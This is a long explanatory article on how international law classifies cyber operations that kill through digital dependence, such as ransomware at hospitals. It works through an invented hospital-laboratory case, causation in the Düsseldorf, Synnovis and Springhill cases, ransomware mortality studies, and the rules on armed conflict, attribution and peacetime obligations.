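# How international law classifies cyber operations that kill through digital dependence

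## Digital dependence and the legal terms needed to classify an operation

A cyber operation uses code or network access to achieve an effect in or through computers. Some can kill, because many people rely on software to stay alive, such as the software that runs a pacemaker, a hospital's records or the pumps of a waterworks. Digital dependence means that a person's life or health relies on a device or service that fails if its software, data or network fails.

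International law has no separate rules for deaths caused through digital dependence. States wrote most of the relevant rules with troops, shells and bombs in mind, so a legal adviser has to work out which of them apply to a lethal cyber operation. There are few precedents. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, points out that few recorded cyber operations have caused physical harm, and that economic loss and disrupted services are far more common.

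A hypothetical case can stand in for the missing real ones. Operators working for State A plant code in the network of a public hospital in State B. One night the code locks the laboratory's information system. No machine breaks, and the analysers and blood fridges keep running, but staff can no longer match a sample to a patient or look up anyone's transfusion history. A man begins to bleed heavily after surgery. Earlier transfusions have left him with antibodies that make the ordinary emergency blood dangerous. The laboratory cannot find compatible units in time, and he dies before dawn. Four days later technicians restore the system from a backup, and it works as before.

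The scenario does not yet specify whether A and B are at war, what the operators wanted, or how much they knew about the hospital. The legal answer may depend on any of these facts.

### Three routes from code to death

The operators could have harmed the same man in other ways. If he had a pacemaker, for example, code that stopped the pacing would act on his body through the device, with no other person involved. This is the most direct method and the one most like a weapon.

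In the laboratory case, the code harms the patient only through a medical service. It deprives the staff of information, so they treat him too late and he dies of a bleed he already had. Doctors can often prevent such a death by going back to paper, borrowing blood or sending patients elsewhere, so the same code may kill a patient at one hospital and only disrupt care at another.

The operators could instead have cut power to the hospital's district, in which case the route to harm would run through infrastructure. The hospital's backup generators would start, but if they failed, the laboratory would lose power along with the rest of the hospital. Ventilators in homes across the district would also lose power, and the operators may not have known that anyone there depended on one.

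Deaths by the second and third routes are indirect effects, meaning harm that follows from an operation's first effect, as the death follows from the power cut. Indirect harm still counts in deciding whether an operation is an attack, even for Israel, which reads the rules on attacks narrowly. Biggio and Kastelic cite Israel's example of code that shuts off the power at a military airfield, where the planners expect this to make an aircraft crash. The length of the causal chain matters more for proof than for classification, because at each added link something other than the code may have caused the death.

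### Five questions about one event

The everyday word "cyberattack" covers all of this, so it is of little use to a legal adviser, who has to answer five separate questions, each governed by different rules. Two more terms need defining first. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains most of the rules on attacks.

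| Question | Where the rule is | What follows from a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a use of force? | UN Charter, Article 2(4) | State A broke the ban on force between States, unless it had a justification such as self-defence |
| Was it an armed attack? | UN Charter, Article 51 | State B may use force in self-defence |
| Was it part of an armed conflict? | Geneva Conventions and custom | IHL applies |
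| Was it an attack in the IHL sense? | Additional Protocol I, Article 49 | The rules on proportionality and precautions in attack apply |
| Did somebody commit a crime? | National criminal law; statutes of international courts | A court may try and punish that person |

The two Charter questions concern States, so they presuppose attribution, the legal rule by which conduct counts as that of a State. Attribution is separate from technical proof of who wrote the code. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of how NATO members answer the two questions. The members judge code by its effects and treat it as a use of force when its consequences are comparable to those of conventional force. Their usual examples are damaged critical infrastructure and downed aircraft, and many would also weigh severe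 economic harm. Most members reserve the term "armed attack" for graver uses of force, but the United States does not make this distinction. The difference could be decisive if an operation caused a single death in a hospital, because a government that draws the distinction might well see a use of force and still doubt that it was grave enough to justify striking back, while the American reading does not require that additional gravity.

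Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the surrounding facts, but whether an operation is an attack under IHL depends on the operation itself. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, and States disagree on whether disabling a system without breaking it can count as violence. The definition covers defensive as well as offensive acts, so a defender's counter-strike is also an attack, regardless of who started the war.

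If the hospital case happens in peacetime, the operation cannot be an IHL attack, because IHL does not apply. It may still be an unlawful use of force, and the death may be a homicide under State B's criminal law. If a gang with no State behind it does the same thing for ransom, the operation is a crime, but neither a use of force nor an IHL attack. If the case happens in the second year of a war between A and B, the two States are already using force, whatever caused this death. The adviser now has to determine whether the operation was an attack and, if so, whether it was lawful, since IHL permits attacks on military targets. A State fighting off an invasion must follow IHL exactly as the invader must.

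Under the narrower reading of Article 49, an operation is an attack if its planners could reasonably expect death, injury or damage when they launched it, whether or not that harm occurs. If code meant for an army's stores system spread to the laboratory in a way that nobody could have foreseen and killed a man, his death would not make the operation an attack. An operation designed to kill him would be an attack even if a technician stopped the code before it harmed him.

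An operation could still be unlawful even if the answer to all five questions is no. Most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule that a State can break, and according to ComplexDiscovery, most would probably find a breach where an operation causes death on another State's territory. Britain treats sovereignty only as a guiding principle.

### The basic rules of IHL

Once IHL applies, the main limits on an operation are the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise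 civilian harm. This includes giving a warning where circumstances allow and calling off the attack if the harm would be excessive.

The duties that apply to an operation depend on whether it is an "attack" under these definitions. Biggio and Kastelic explain that a military operation short of an attack must still respect distinction, and that those who conduct it owe civilians "constant care", but that the other duties do not apply. Suppose State A targets a military computer system and the planners know that disabling it will also disable the civilian laboratory. They have to estimate the harm to patients beforehand and weigh it against the military gain only if the operation is an attack, because the rule of proportionality does not otherwise apply.

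No IHL treaty mentions laboratory software. But under the principle of humanity, which is one of the two foundations of IHL along with military necessity, an act is not allowed merely because no specific rule forbids it.

### What counts as law

Treaties bind the States that have joined them, while custom binds States generally, with a possible exception for a State that has persistently objected. Custom arises from what States do in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but American forces must still observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, which are in the Protocol and are also custom.

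Custom specific to cyber operations is much harder to find. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* explains that this is because States keep most of what they do in this field secret and seldom say in public what they think the law is. Lawyers therefore pay close attention to national positions, which are published statements of how a State interprets international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic counted 36 at the end of 2025, of which 32 deal with IHL. Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) puts the number at 37 in October 2026. Roughly four in five of the UN's 193 members have published no position of their own, although the African Union and the European Union have issued joint positions.

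Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that the legal weight of national positions is unsettled, but that they at least help to interpret treaties and count as *opinio juris*. A study covered in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* recommends that governments clarify this. One State's position cannot bind another, but many positions that agree are good evidence of what the law is. Where a position does not address a point, Kasper and Veersalu warn against treating the silence as consent.

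### The Tallinn Manuals

The Tallinn Manual is the best-known book on the subject, and it is not law either. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia that NATO accredits but does not run, invited independent experts to set down how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Their manual, published in 2013, covered the use of force and armed conflict. A second group wrote rules for peacetime, and a combined edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, replaced the first in 2017. It added a rule on individual criminal responsibility but otherwise does not cover international criminal law. The experts spoke only for themselves, and the CCDCOE says the book does not represent the views of NATO or any State. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, complained on the law site Just Security that some people called the first edition "NATO doctrine".

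Every expert in the drafting group had to consent to each rule in the text and accept that it stated the law as it is, not as it ought to be. Observers from outside organisations joined the debate but could not block a rule. Delegations from more than 50 States and international organisations also commented unofficially on drafts of the second edition at meetings in The Hague. The need for unanimity made the rules broad. Schmitt himself called Rule 2, on a State's authority over cyber infrastructure in its territory, "hardly a normative epiphany".

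The experts recorded their disagreements in the commentary under each rule, where the wording shows how much support each view had. The commentary may describe them as evenly split or as divided into a majority and a minority. "A few" means one or two experts. When they only "acknowledge" a view, usually a State holds it and none of them shared it. On some points, they noted that the law is unsettled.

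Rule 92 defines a cyber attack for the purposes of IHL, while Rule 71 covers the "armed attack" of the UN Charter. A lawyer quoting the material on Rule 92 must check whether the passage states the rule itself or only the view of some experts. All the experts agreed that an operation is an attack when it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, but they disagreed about when a loss of function counts as damage. According to Liivoja, the majority counted it if physical parts had to be replaced. A minority also counted some losses that required no new parts, and some experts did not accept even the majority's view. The hospital laboratory in the invented case needed no new parts, so an adviser can cite the rule itself to call its shutdown an attack only if the operators could foresee that patients would die or be injured. Otherwise, the adviser is relying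 on a minority of the experts and should say so.

The manual is also dated, since it reflects the law as its experts found it in June 2016, before most of the national positions existed. In 2021 the CCDCOE launched a five-year project to produce a third edition that would cover what States have since said and done. It announced that this edition would also be a non-binding work of scholarship. The edition is still in preparation, and Just Security's author page for Marko Milanovic, a professor at the University of Reading, lists him as co-general editor of the "ongoing" project. For now, the 2017 edition is the one to cite.

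### What States have agreed at the UN

In 2013 a UN Group of Governmental Experts, a panel of specialists from a limited number of countries, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to States' use of information technology. The General Assembly later confirmed this. In 2015 a further group added eleven norms of responsible behaviour. These norms are voluntary, so like the manuals, and unlike treaties, they do not bind States. WiredGov's commentary *UN Norms* (2026) considers them the high point of the whole negotiation.

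States have agreed on much less about international humanitarian law (IHL). The expert group of 2021 noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict and called for more study of how it applies. An open-ended working group, open to any UN member, repeated the point until its work ended in July 2025. Biggio and Kastelic observe that the group's final report only acknowledged that a growing number of States had expressed an opinion.

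The working group agreed by consensus on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* records. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16 of December 2025. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled an organisational session for March 2026, a first substantive meeting for 20 to 24 July and meetings of thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. The Mechanism's agenda covers digital dependence, though not under that name. At the July meeting, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegations raised malicious activity against healthcare, energy and water, and one of the two thematic groups deals with threats to critical infrastructure.

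A new treaty is unlikely soon. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July. No NATO member's published position asks for a new treaty regime. Liivoja considers broad reform of the IHL treaties unrealistic for the time being and expects the law to develop through operational guidance, national legislation and States' published positions.

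## Tracing a death back to a cyber operation

Before an adviser can apply any rule to a death, someone has to establish that the cyber operation contributed to it. This is hard even in the invented hospital case, where the operators locked the laboratory's system and a man who needed matched blood died that night. He was already bleeding, doctors and managers made decisions between the lockout and his death, and some patients with such a bleed die even in hospitals where every computer works.

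### How investigators build the chain

Investigators first need a timeline showing the hour each service stopped and the hour it came back. A service may stop long after the intrusion, because code can sit in a network for weeks before anyone triggers it, and a hospital may switch off healthy systems itself to keep the code from spreading. If a patient died an hour before the laboratory's system locked, the inquiry ends because the lockout could not have caused the death.

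The outage also leaves less evidence. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* that hospital staff normally report adverse events through the computers that the code has disabled. The researchers also found posts by hospital workers who feared for their jobs if they reported problems. Investigators may have to rely on paper notes, ambulance logs, data stored on individual devices and interviews.

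Next they identify the care that this patient lacked, since showing that the hospital was offline is not enough. The bleeding man went without compatible blood because his antibody history was unavailable. A patient on the next ward who needed nothing from the laboratory that night lost no care to the outage, even if he died at the same hour.

Lawyers next ask whether the man would have died when he did if the laboratory had been working, which they call the but-for test. Medical experts answer this from the autopsy, the charts and the usual results of prompt treatment. In most criminal law, bringing a death forward counts as causing it, even if the man had little time left. A civil court usually asks whether the outage more likely than not made the difference, while a criminal court has to be sure. If matched blood saves 70% of patients with such a bleed, his family could win a claim for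 damages on that evidence alone, but a prosecutor would probably fail.

The last step is to look for intervening causes. Perhaps the surgeon waited for matched blood when he should have risked using the emergency units, the hospital kept no offline copy of its antibody records, and the ambulance bringing blood from the next town arrived late. The man might have lived if any one of these had gone differently, so each is a but-for cause, as the code is. The legal question is whether any of them breaks the chain of causation between the code and the death, so that the operators are not responsible for it.

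Courts seldom let a doctor's mistake break the chain of causation. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), the English Court of Appeal upheld a murder conviction even though the victim's gunshot wounds no longer threatened his life and he died of a complication his doctors had failed to recognise. The operators in the hospital case would have an even weaker argument, since the surgeon chose badly partly because they had deprived him of information. The hospital's lack of a copy of the records might make it liable too, but would not normally excuse the operators. A nurse who deliberately poisoned the patient during the outage, however, would break the chain.

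### Düsseldorf: a delay that made no difference

In September 2020, ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, took Düsseldorf University Hospital's systems offline. The hospital lost its connection to the ambulance network, The Local reported, and a critically ill woman went to a hospital in Wuppertal instead. Her treatment began an hour late, and she died shortly afterwards. Prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide, computer sabotage and attempted blackmail. According to DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020), the hospital may not have been the intended target.

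Much of the causal chain was unusually clear, because investigators knew when the outage began, which service the woman had missed and how long she had waited. But the homicide case failed on the but-for test. Markus Hartmann, the Cologne prosecutor who led the case, told *Wired* in November 2020 that his team had consulted doctors, obtained an autopsy and reconstructed the events minute by minute. They concluded that the woman was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died even if she had been treated in Düsseldorf. Without a causal link to the death, prosecutors could not bring a homicide charge, whatever the hackers had intended.

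The prosecutors' finding applied only to this patient. They did not conclude that sending ambulances elsewhere is safe, and the same delay might have killed a patient with a more treatable condition. People still describe the case as a killing by ransomware. Straw and colleagues (2026) mention it as a death that news outlets attributed to delays in emergency care.

### Synnovis: a contributing factor

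The London case resembles the invented one more closely. Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024 ransomware sharply reduced the number of tests it could process, which delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). The affected hospitals and other services then reviewed their patients' records for harm.

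A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, one of the affected hospital groups, said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the incident. The trade journal HSJ first reported the death. The trust's investigation had identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which the ransomware had caused. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyber operation had caused or contributed to a death.

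"Contributed" is weaker than it may sound, because the trust did not say publicly that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, or how much the other factors mattered. NHS safety investigations are meant to help hospitals learn from incidents, while courts and coroners decide liability and the cause of death. A prosecutor could use the finding as a lead, but would still need medical evidence on what the result would have shown, what doctors would have done with it and whether that would have saved the patient.

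### Springhill: a dispute over intervening causes

Nicko Silar was born at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 17 July 2019, while the hospital was dealing with a ransomware attack. She had severe brain injuries and died at nine months. Her mother, Teiranni Kidd, alleged that failed electronic devices had prevented the doctor from properly monitoring the baby during delivery (Associated Press, 2021). HIPAA Journal reports further allegations that staff distracted by the outage omitted tests that would have shown the umbilical cord around the baby's neck, and that a wireless tracker for locating medical staff was out of use. Kidd also alleged that a neonatologist took eight minutes to reach the baby after the birth.

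Nearly every link in this causal chain involves a human decision. Campus Safety's *Lawsuit* repeats a press report that the hospital shut down its own network on 16 July, the day Kidd arrived, to protect its data. The hospital had publicly acknowledged the incident a week earlier and said that patient care would not suffer. Kidd said she would have gone elsewhere if anyone had told her about the state of its systems. The hospital blamed the doctor, who had known about the outage and gone ahead. The doctor denied doing anything that hurt the baby.

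Kidd sued the hospital, the doctor and the doctor's practice over their handling of the outage. The parties settled, and no court ruled on whether the ransomware caused the death. A ruling in her favour might not have helped a prosecutor pursue the hackers. ECRI's *Obstetrics* (2018) reports on an earlier Alabama case, over a stillbirth, in which the State's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors to consider whether prompt diagnosis and treatment would have left the patient better off than the inferior care did. A family can meet that test with evidence well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

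### What the mortality studies measured

Disruptions to care are common, even though confirmed deaths are rare. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of ransomware incidents at American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected patient care. Hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere, lost electronic systems or postponed scheduled treatment. Because there are so many disruptions, researchers can look for extra deaths across many hospitals without investigating any single one.

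The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware incidents from 2016 to 2021 to claims records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. It focuses on patients who were already in hospital when the ransomware struck, because the hospital had admitted them without knowing an attack was coming. A simple count of deaths before and during an outage would mislead, because hospitals under attack turn patients away and the mix of patients may change.

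They compared these patients with others whose stay had ended in the five weeks before the incident. Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, so some difference in deaths is normal. To remove that difference, the researchers made the same comparison over the same dates at hospitals without ransomware and subtracted the result. They used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first was similar hospitals in the same State but in a different referral region, far enough away not to receive the diverted patients. The second was hospitals that ransomware would hit at least five weeks later.

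The study used data on 148 affected hospitals. Neprash and colleagues report in their appendix that in-hospital mortality rose by 1.27 percentage points from a baseline of 3.74% when measured against the first comparison group, and by 1.40 points from a baseline of 3.64% against the second. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%. The standard errors are large enough that the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.3 points. Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate of a total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years.

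Several checks support the conclusion that ransomware caused the rise in deaths. Neither a hospital's earlier death rate nor its number of patients predicted the week of an attack. Leaving out the two largest incidents lowered the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but made them less precise. In an earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a larger rise in deaths in the 31 incidents where the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption was responsible.

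The same manuscript gives two reasons for caution. Its main estimate with the first comparison group was only 0.77 points and barely significant, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the version of the analysis. The researchers also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The effect may have been too small to stand out over the longer period, or some of the patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died a few weeks later. In the second case, less life would have been lost, but legally these would still be deaths that the outage had brought forward.

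Harm may also spread to hospitals whose own systems were not attacked. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied a ransomware attack in San Diego that disrupted four hospitals for a month from 1 May 2021. They examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments of a neighbouring hospital group before, during and after the outage. During the outage, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of people who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the time to a brain scan hardly changed. The study did not measure deaths, and it had no comparison group elsewhere, so other events that May could account for part of the increase.

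Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same weeks. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%, then recovered to about 41%. The first two percentages represent only four of ten patients before the outage and one of 22 during it. Survival to discharge also fell, from four of ten to four of 22, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suspected that diverted ambulances had taken longer to arrive, but they lacked complete transport times and called the idea speculative.

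Neprash and colleagues found no significant nationwide rise in mortality among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. This is consistent with the San Diego result, because patients already in bed do not depend on an ambulance. But it means the evidence for deaths at neighbouring hospitals is much weaker than the evidence for deaths at the hospitals attacked with ransomware.

British data are mixed on whether WannaCry, a worm that disrupted the NHS in May 2017, was linked to higher mortality. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but, as Dameff and colleagues recount, mortality did not differ. Technicians had stopped the worm within a day, and hospitals recovered fairly quickly. *Impact of primary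 to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, by contrast, links disruption from WannaCry to a higher hospital mortality index for 2017. A few days of disruption are unlikely to change a whole year's index much, so the link may reflect which hospitals the worm infected more than what it did to their patients.

The most recent overview, published by Straw and colleagues in September 2026, draws on 184 Reddit posts and 59 studies from 13 countries to catalogue 316 harms to patients. Some of the posts describe deaths, including that of a newborn after a problem with a fetal monitor, but nobody has investigated these accounts as the Düsseldorf prosecutors investigated their case. Straw and colleagues warn that their catalogue shows recurring kinds of harm but cannot show how often they occur. Longer-term effects are still largely unmeasured. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware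 attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a project led by Neprash that will study them at rural hospitals and at hospitals serving poor patients.

### Named victims and excess deaths

A named victim is a particular person whose death investigators can examine. Excess deaths are the number of deaths beyond those that would have occurred without the outage. Nobody can identify the 69 to 76 Medicare patients in the American estimate, because their deaths are indistinguishable from the others in the data.

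Such a figure is not enough to convict anyone of killing a particular patient. Suppose that 100 patients would have died in normal conditions and that 136 die during an outage, a rise in the middle of the range that Neprash and colleagues found. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the chance that any one of them belongs to the 36 excess deaths is 36 in 136, or about 26%, which is below even the civil standard of "more likely than not". The chance is probably lower still for the patients in the study, because people who are in hospital on a given day are sicker, and die more often in normal times, than the average admitted patient used for the baseline.

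Evidence about an individual patient can change that figure substantially. It is much higher for the man who bled to death while the laboratory could not find his blood type, and almost zero for a patient with terminal cancer who missed no treatment. A prosecutor therefore needs the medical file of the patient who died, and statistics can only help an expert say what usually happens to people in that condition.

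The statistics are stronger than any single case for showing the scale of the harm from a campaign against a State's hospitals. When a State points to a named death, someone can always reply that the patient was too ill to save or that a doctor made a mistake. Such factors largely cancel out when averaged over 148 hospitals, leaving good evidence that disabling hospital systems kills people. The State could rely on this evidence without naming a victim, although it would still have to prove who was behind the campaign.

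### Cause after the event and expectation before it

Investigators determine after an operation whether the code caused a death. Under the "reasonably expected" test for an IHL attack, planners and their legal advisers must judge beforehand whether a death is to be expected, and their conclusion can differ from the investigators' finding. The woman diverted from Düsseldorf would have died anyway, but anyone who deliberately cut an emergency hospital off from the ambulance network could have foreseen that some patient might arrive too late. Whether the Düsseldorf hackers knew they were hitting a hospital is a matter of criminal intent.

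Proving how someone died also does not show that anyone should have expected the death. In the earlier example of code that spread unforeseeably from an army's stores system, an autopsy might establish the cause of death beyond doubt but provide no evidence of what the planners could have known.

Planners can be expected to know much more about these deaths than they could a few years ago. When Dameff and colleagues published in 2023, they knew of only one earlier study with data on patient outcomes after ransomware. That study examined WannaCry and found no effect on mortality, and a planner in 2020 could have cited it in good faith. By late 2026, a peer-reviewed estimate puts the rise in deaths among patients already admitted at more than a third, and a planner who ignores it will find it harder to call such deaths unforeseeable. Planners also have tools for estimating harm at a particular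 target. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures*, for instance, presents a computer model of how much longer treatment takes when ransomware disables a hospital's imaging.

The American estimate works out at roughly one death for every two hospitals hit. It leaves out younger patients and those who arrived after the outage began, and it covers attacks by criminals who wanted money and so had a reason to let the hospital recover. A State that wiped the data instead of encrypting it for ransom might keep a hospital down for longer. At the estimated rate, it is uncertain whether an attack on a single hospital will kill anyone, but an operation that disables forty hospitals would cause about twenty deaths on average. Its planners would have to expect those deaths, even though investigators might never be able to tell which patients died because of the operation.

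## Deciding which rules apply: peace, use of force or armed conflict

Once the evidence links a death to a cyber operation, an adviser has to determine which law governed the operation. The adviser first checks whether an armed conflict existed and whether the operation was sufficiently connected with it, because international humanitarian law applies only if both are true. The adviser then decides whether the conduct is attributable to a State. If there was no armed conflict, the adviser turns to the peacetime rules between States, human rights law and ordinary criminal law.

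The first two steps sometimes have to be taken in reverse order. In a war that is already under way, IHL can bind hackers whom no State controls. But if the cyber operation would itself start a war between States, attribution has to come first, because such a war exists only if a State was behind the operation.

### Whether an armed conflict exists

An international armed conflict exists when States use armed force against each other, even if none has declared war and every government involved denies the conflict. Some scholars think the fighting must reach a certain intensity, but the prevailing view is that even a brief exchange is enough. The threshold is higher when a State fights an armed group, or when groups fight each other. The hostilities must be intense, and each group must be organised, with something like a command structure and enough discipline to comply with IHL.

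The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber operations as a trigger of the law of armed conflict*, a worked scenario that the CCDCOE hosts online, applies these tests to cyber operations. Cyber operations alone will rarely reach the intensity needed for a conflict with an armed group. A ransomware gang is therefore hardly ever a party to an armed conflict, even if it disables many hospitals.

The position between States is less certain. In the scenario, a group that State B supports temporarily disables part of State A's power grid, then opens the floodgates of several dams, killing several people. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, it is doubtful that the power cut could make IHL apply, since it only interrupted a service temporarily, but the answer might change if death, injury or destruction was foreseeable. Opening the floodgates would be enough if State B was sufficiently involved, because the effects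 resemble those of conventional weapons.

The hospital laboratory case falls between those of the grid and the dams. Nothing broke, but a man died, and the operators may have been able to foresee his death. If they could, and they were acting for State A, one can reasonably argue that the operation alone started an international armed conflict and that IHL governed it from the outset. A government would probably hesitate to say this about a single death, but an adviser who applies peacetime law still has to explain why the operation did not start an armed conflict.

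### Whether the operation is connected with the conflict

A lot of crime and espionage takes place during a war without being part of it. International courts have defined the connection an act must have to the conflict, known as the nexus, mainly in war crimes trials. In *Kunarac* (2002), the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the conflict must at least have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the act, the way he committed it or his purpose. In *Rutaganda* (2003), the Rwanda tribunal's appeals chamber added that a man who uses wartime disorder to murder a neighbour he has hated for years does not, for that reason alone, commit a war crime.

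The same reasoning applies to a gang that extorts money from a hospital in a country at war. The war may have made the hospital easier to hack, perhaps because its IT staff are at the front, but the gang wants money, as it would in peacetime. The result would be different if the gang chose the hospital because it was treating wounded soldiers.

The Tallinn Manual records a disagreement among its experts about how closely a warring State's cyber operation must be connected to the conflict for IHL to apply. Some thought IHL governs any cyber operation by one party against its opponent. Others required that the operation further the hostilities, which would exclude, for example, a trade ministry's theft of commercial secrets from an enemy company. An operation meant to kill or disable would normally meet both tests.

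When two States have been hacking each other for years, the timing of an operation can determine which rules apply to it. Articles of War's *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War* makes this point about Iran and Israel. Much of their long exchange of sabotage took place in a grey zone between war and peace and is hard to classify, whereas the operations that accompanied their open warfare in June 2025 had a recognisable legal setting.

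### Whether a State is responsible

The rules of attribution come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat most of the Articles as customary international law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 4, a State is responsible for what its organs do, including its armed forces, police and intelligence services, even if an official acting in that capacity exceeds orders. Article 5 extends this to other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison.

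Governments often work through outsiders, whose conduct is usually attributed to the State under Article 8. This article applies if they acted on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. A State can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11, by acknowledging and adopting conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran.

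Courts disagree about how much control is needed. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained, supplied and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. But the Court would not attribute the contras' violations of IHL to the United States without proof that it had "effective control" over the operations in which they occurred. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this standard in *Tadić* (1999) and required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the State both supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activities.

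In *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), the ICJ kept the effective control test for State responsibility but said that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. The Court therefore did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although it held that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for using overall control for both purposes.

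Under the two standards, a state can, oddly, be in an armed conflict because of an operation for which it is not responsible. In the dam scenario, State B gives the hackers money, then undisclosed software flaws suited to industrial systems, and finally continuous guidance during the operations. Money and tools alone would meet neither standard. With the guidance added, the Cyber Law Toolkit finds overall control, which would put States A and B in an armed conflict, but not effective control, which the ICJ's test requires for State B to be responsible.

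### What remains in peacetime

If State A's operators disable a hospital in State B and a patient dies, State A has probably broken international law, even if the operation was not a use of force under the UN Charter. The simplest ground is a violation of sovereignty. Britain does not treat sovereignty as a binding rule, so it has to rely on the prohibition of intervention instead.

According to the *Nicaragua* judgment, a prohibited intervention uses coercion on matters a State is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. A one-off sabotage of a laboratory fits this definition poorly if the operators demanded nothing and were not trying to change State B's conduct. Britain reads coercion more broadly. Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, said in 2022 that a State would breach the rule if it used covert cyber operations to coercively restrict or prevent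 essential medical services. On that reading, Britain could call the laboratory operation unlawful without relying on sovereignty.

If a gang on State A's territory carried out the operation without State A's help, the operation cannot be attributed to State A, but State A may still be responsible for failing to act. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the ICJ held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors killed by mines in Albanian waters, although it did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, and that no State may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other States.

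The Tallinn experts applied this duty of due diligence to cyber operations. Several governments, including the American and British, doubt that customary law imposes such a duty in cyberspace. Governments that accept the duty require only reasonable steps, so a State that learned of the gang from the newspapers and then shut down the gang's servers would have complied.

Human rights law protects the patient himself. His own State must take reasonable care to protect his life and must investigate his death, whoever caused it. It is less clear whether State A owed him anything, since human rights treaties generally protect people within a State's jurisdiction, and he was in another country. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that a State must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", but the United States rejects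 that position. In *Carter v Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London, accepting that a targeted killing abroad can fall within a State's jurisdiction. Code that stopped a chosen man's pacemaker would resemble that case more closely than the laboratory outage does.

Whichever of these rules apply, State B can also use criminal law to investigate the operators for computer offences and homicide, whether or not they worked for a government. German prosecutors opened such an investigation after the Düsseldorf outage.

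### When a cyber operation is a use of force

The UN Charter does not define force. Its drafters rejected a proposal to extend Article 2(4) to economic pressure, and later interpretation has largely confined the article to armed force. The ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapon a State employs, so States readily accept that code can qualify as force, but they have had to work out when it does.

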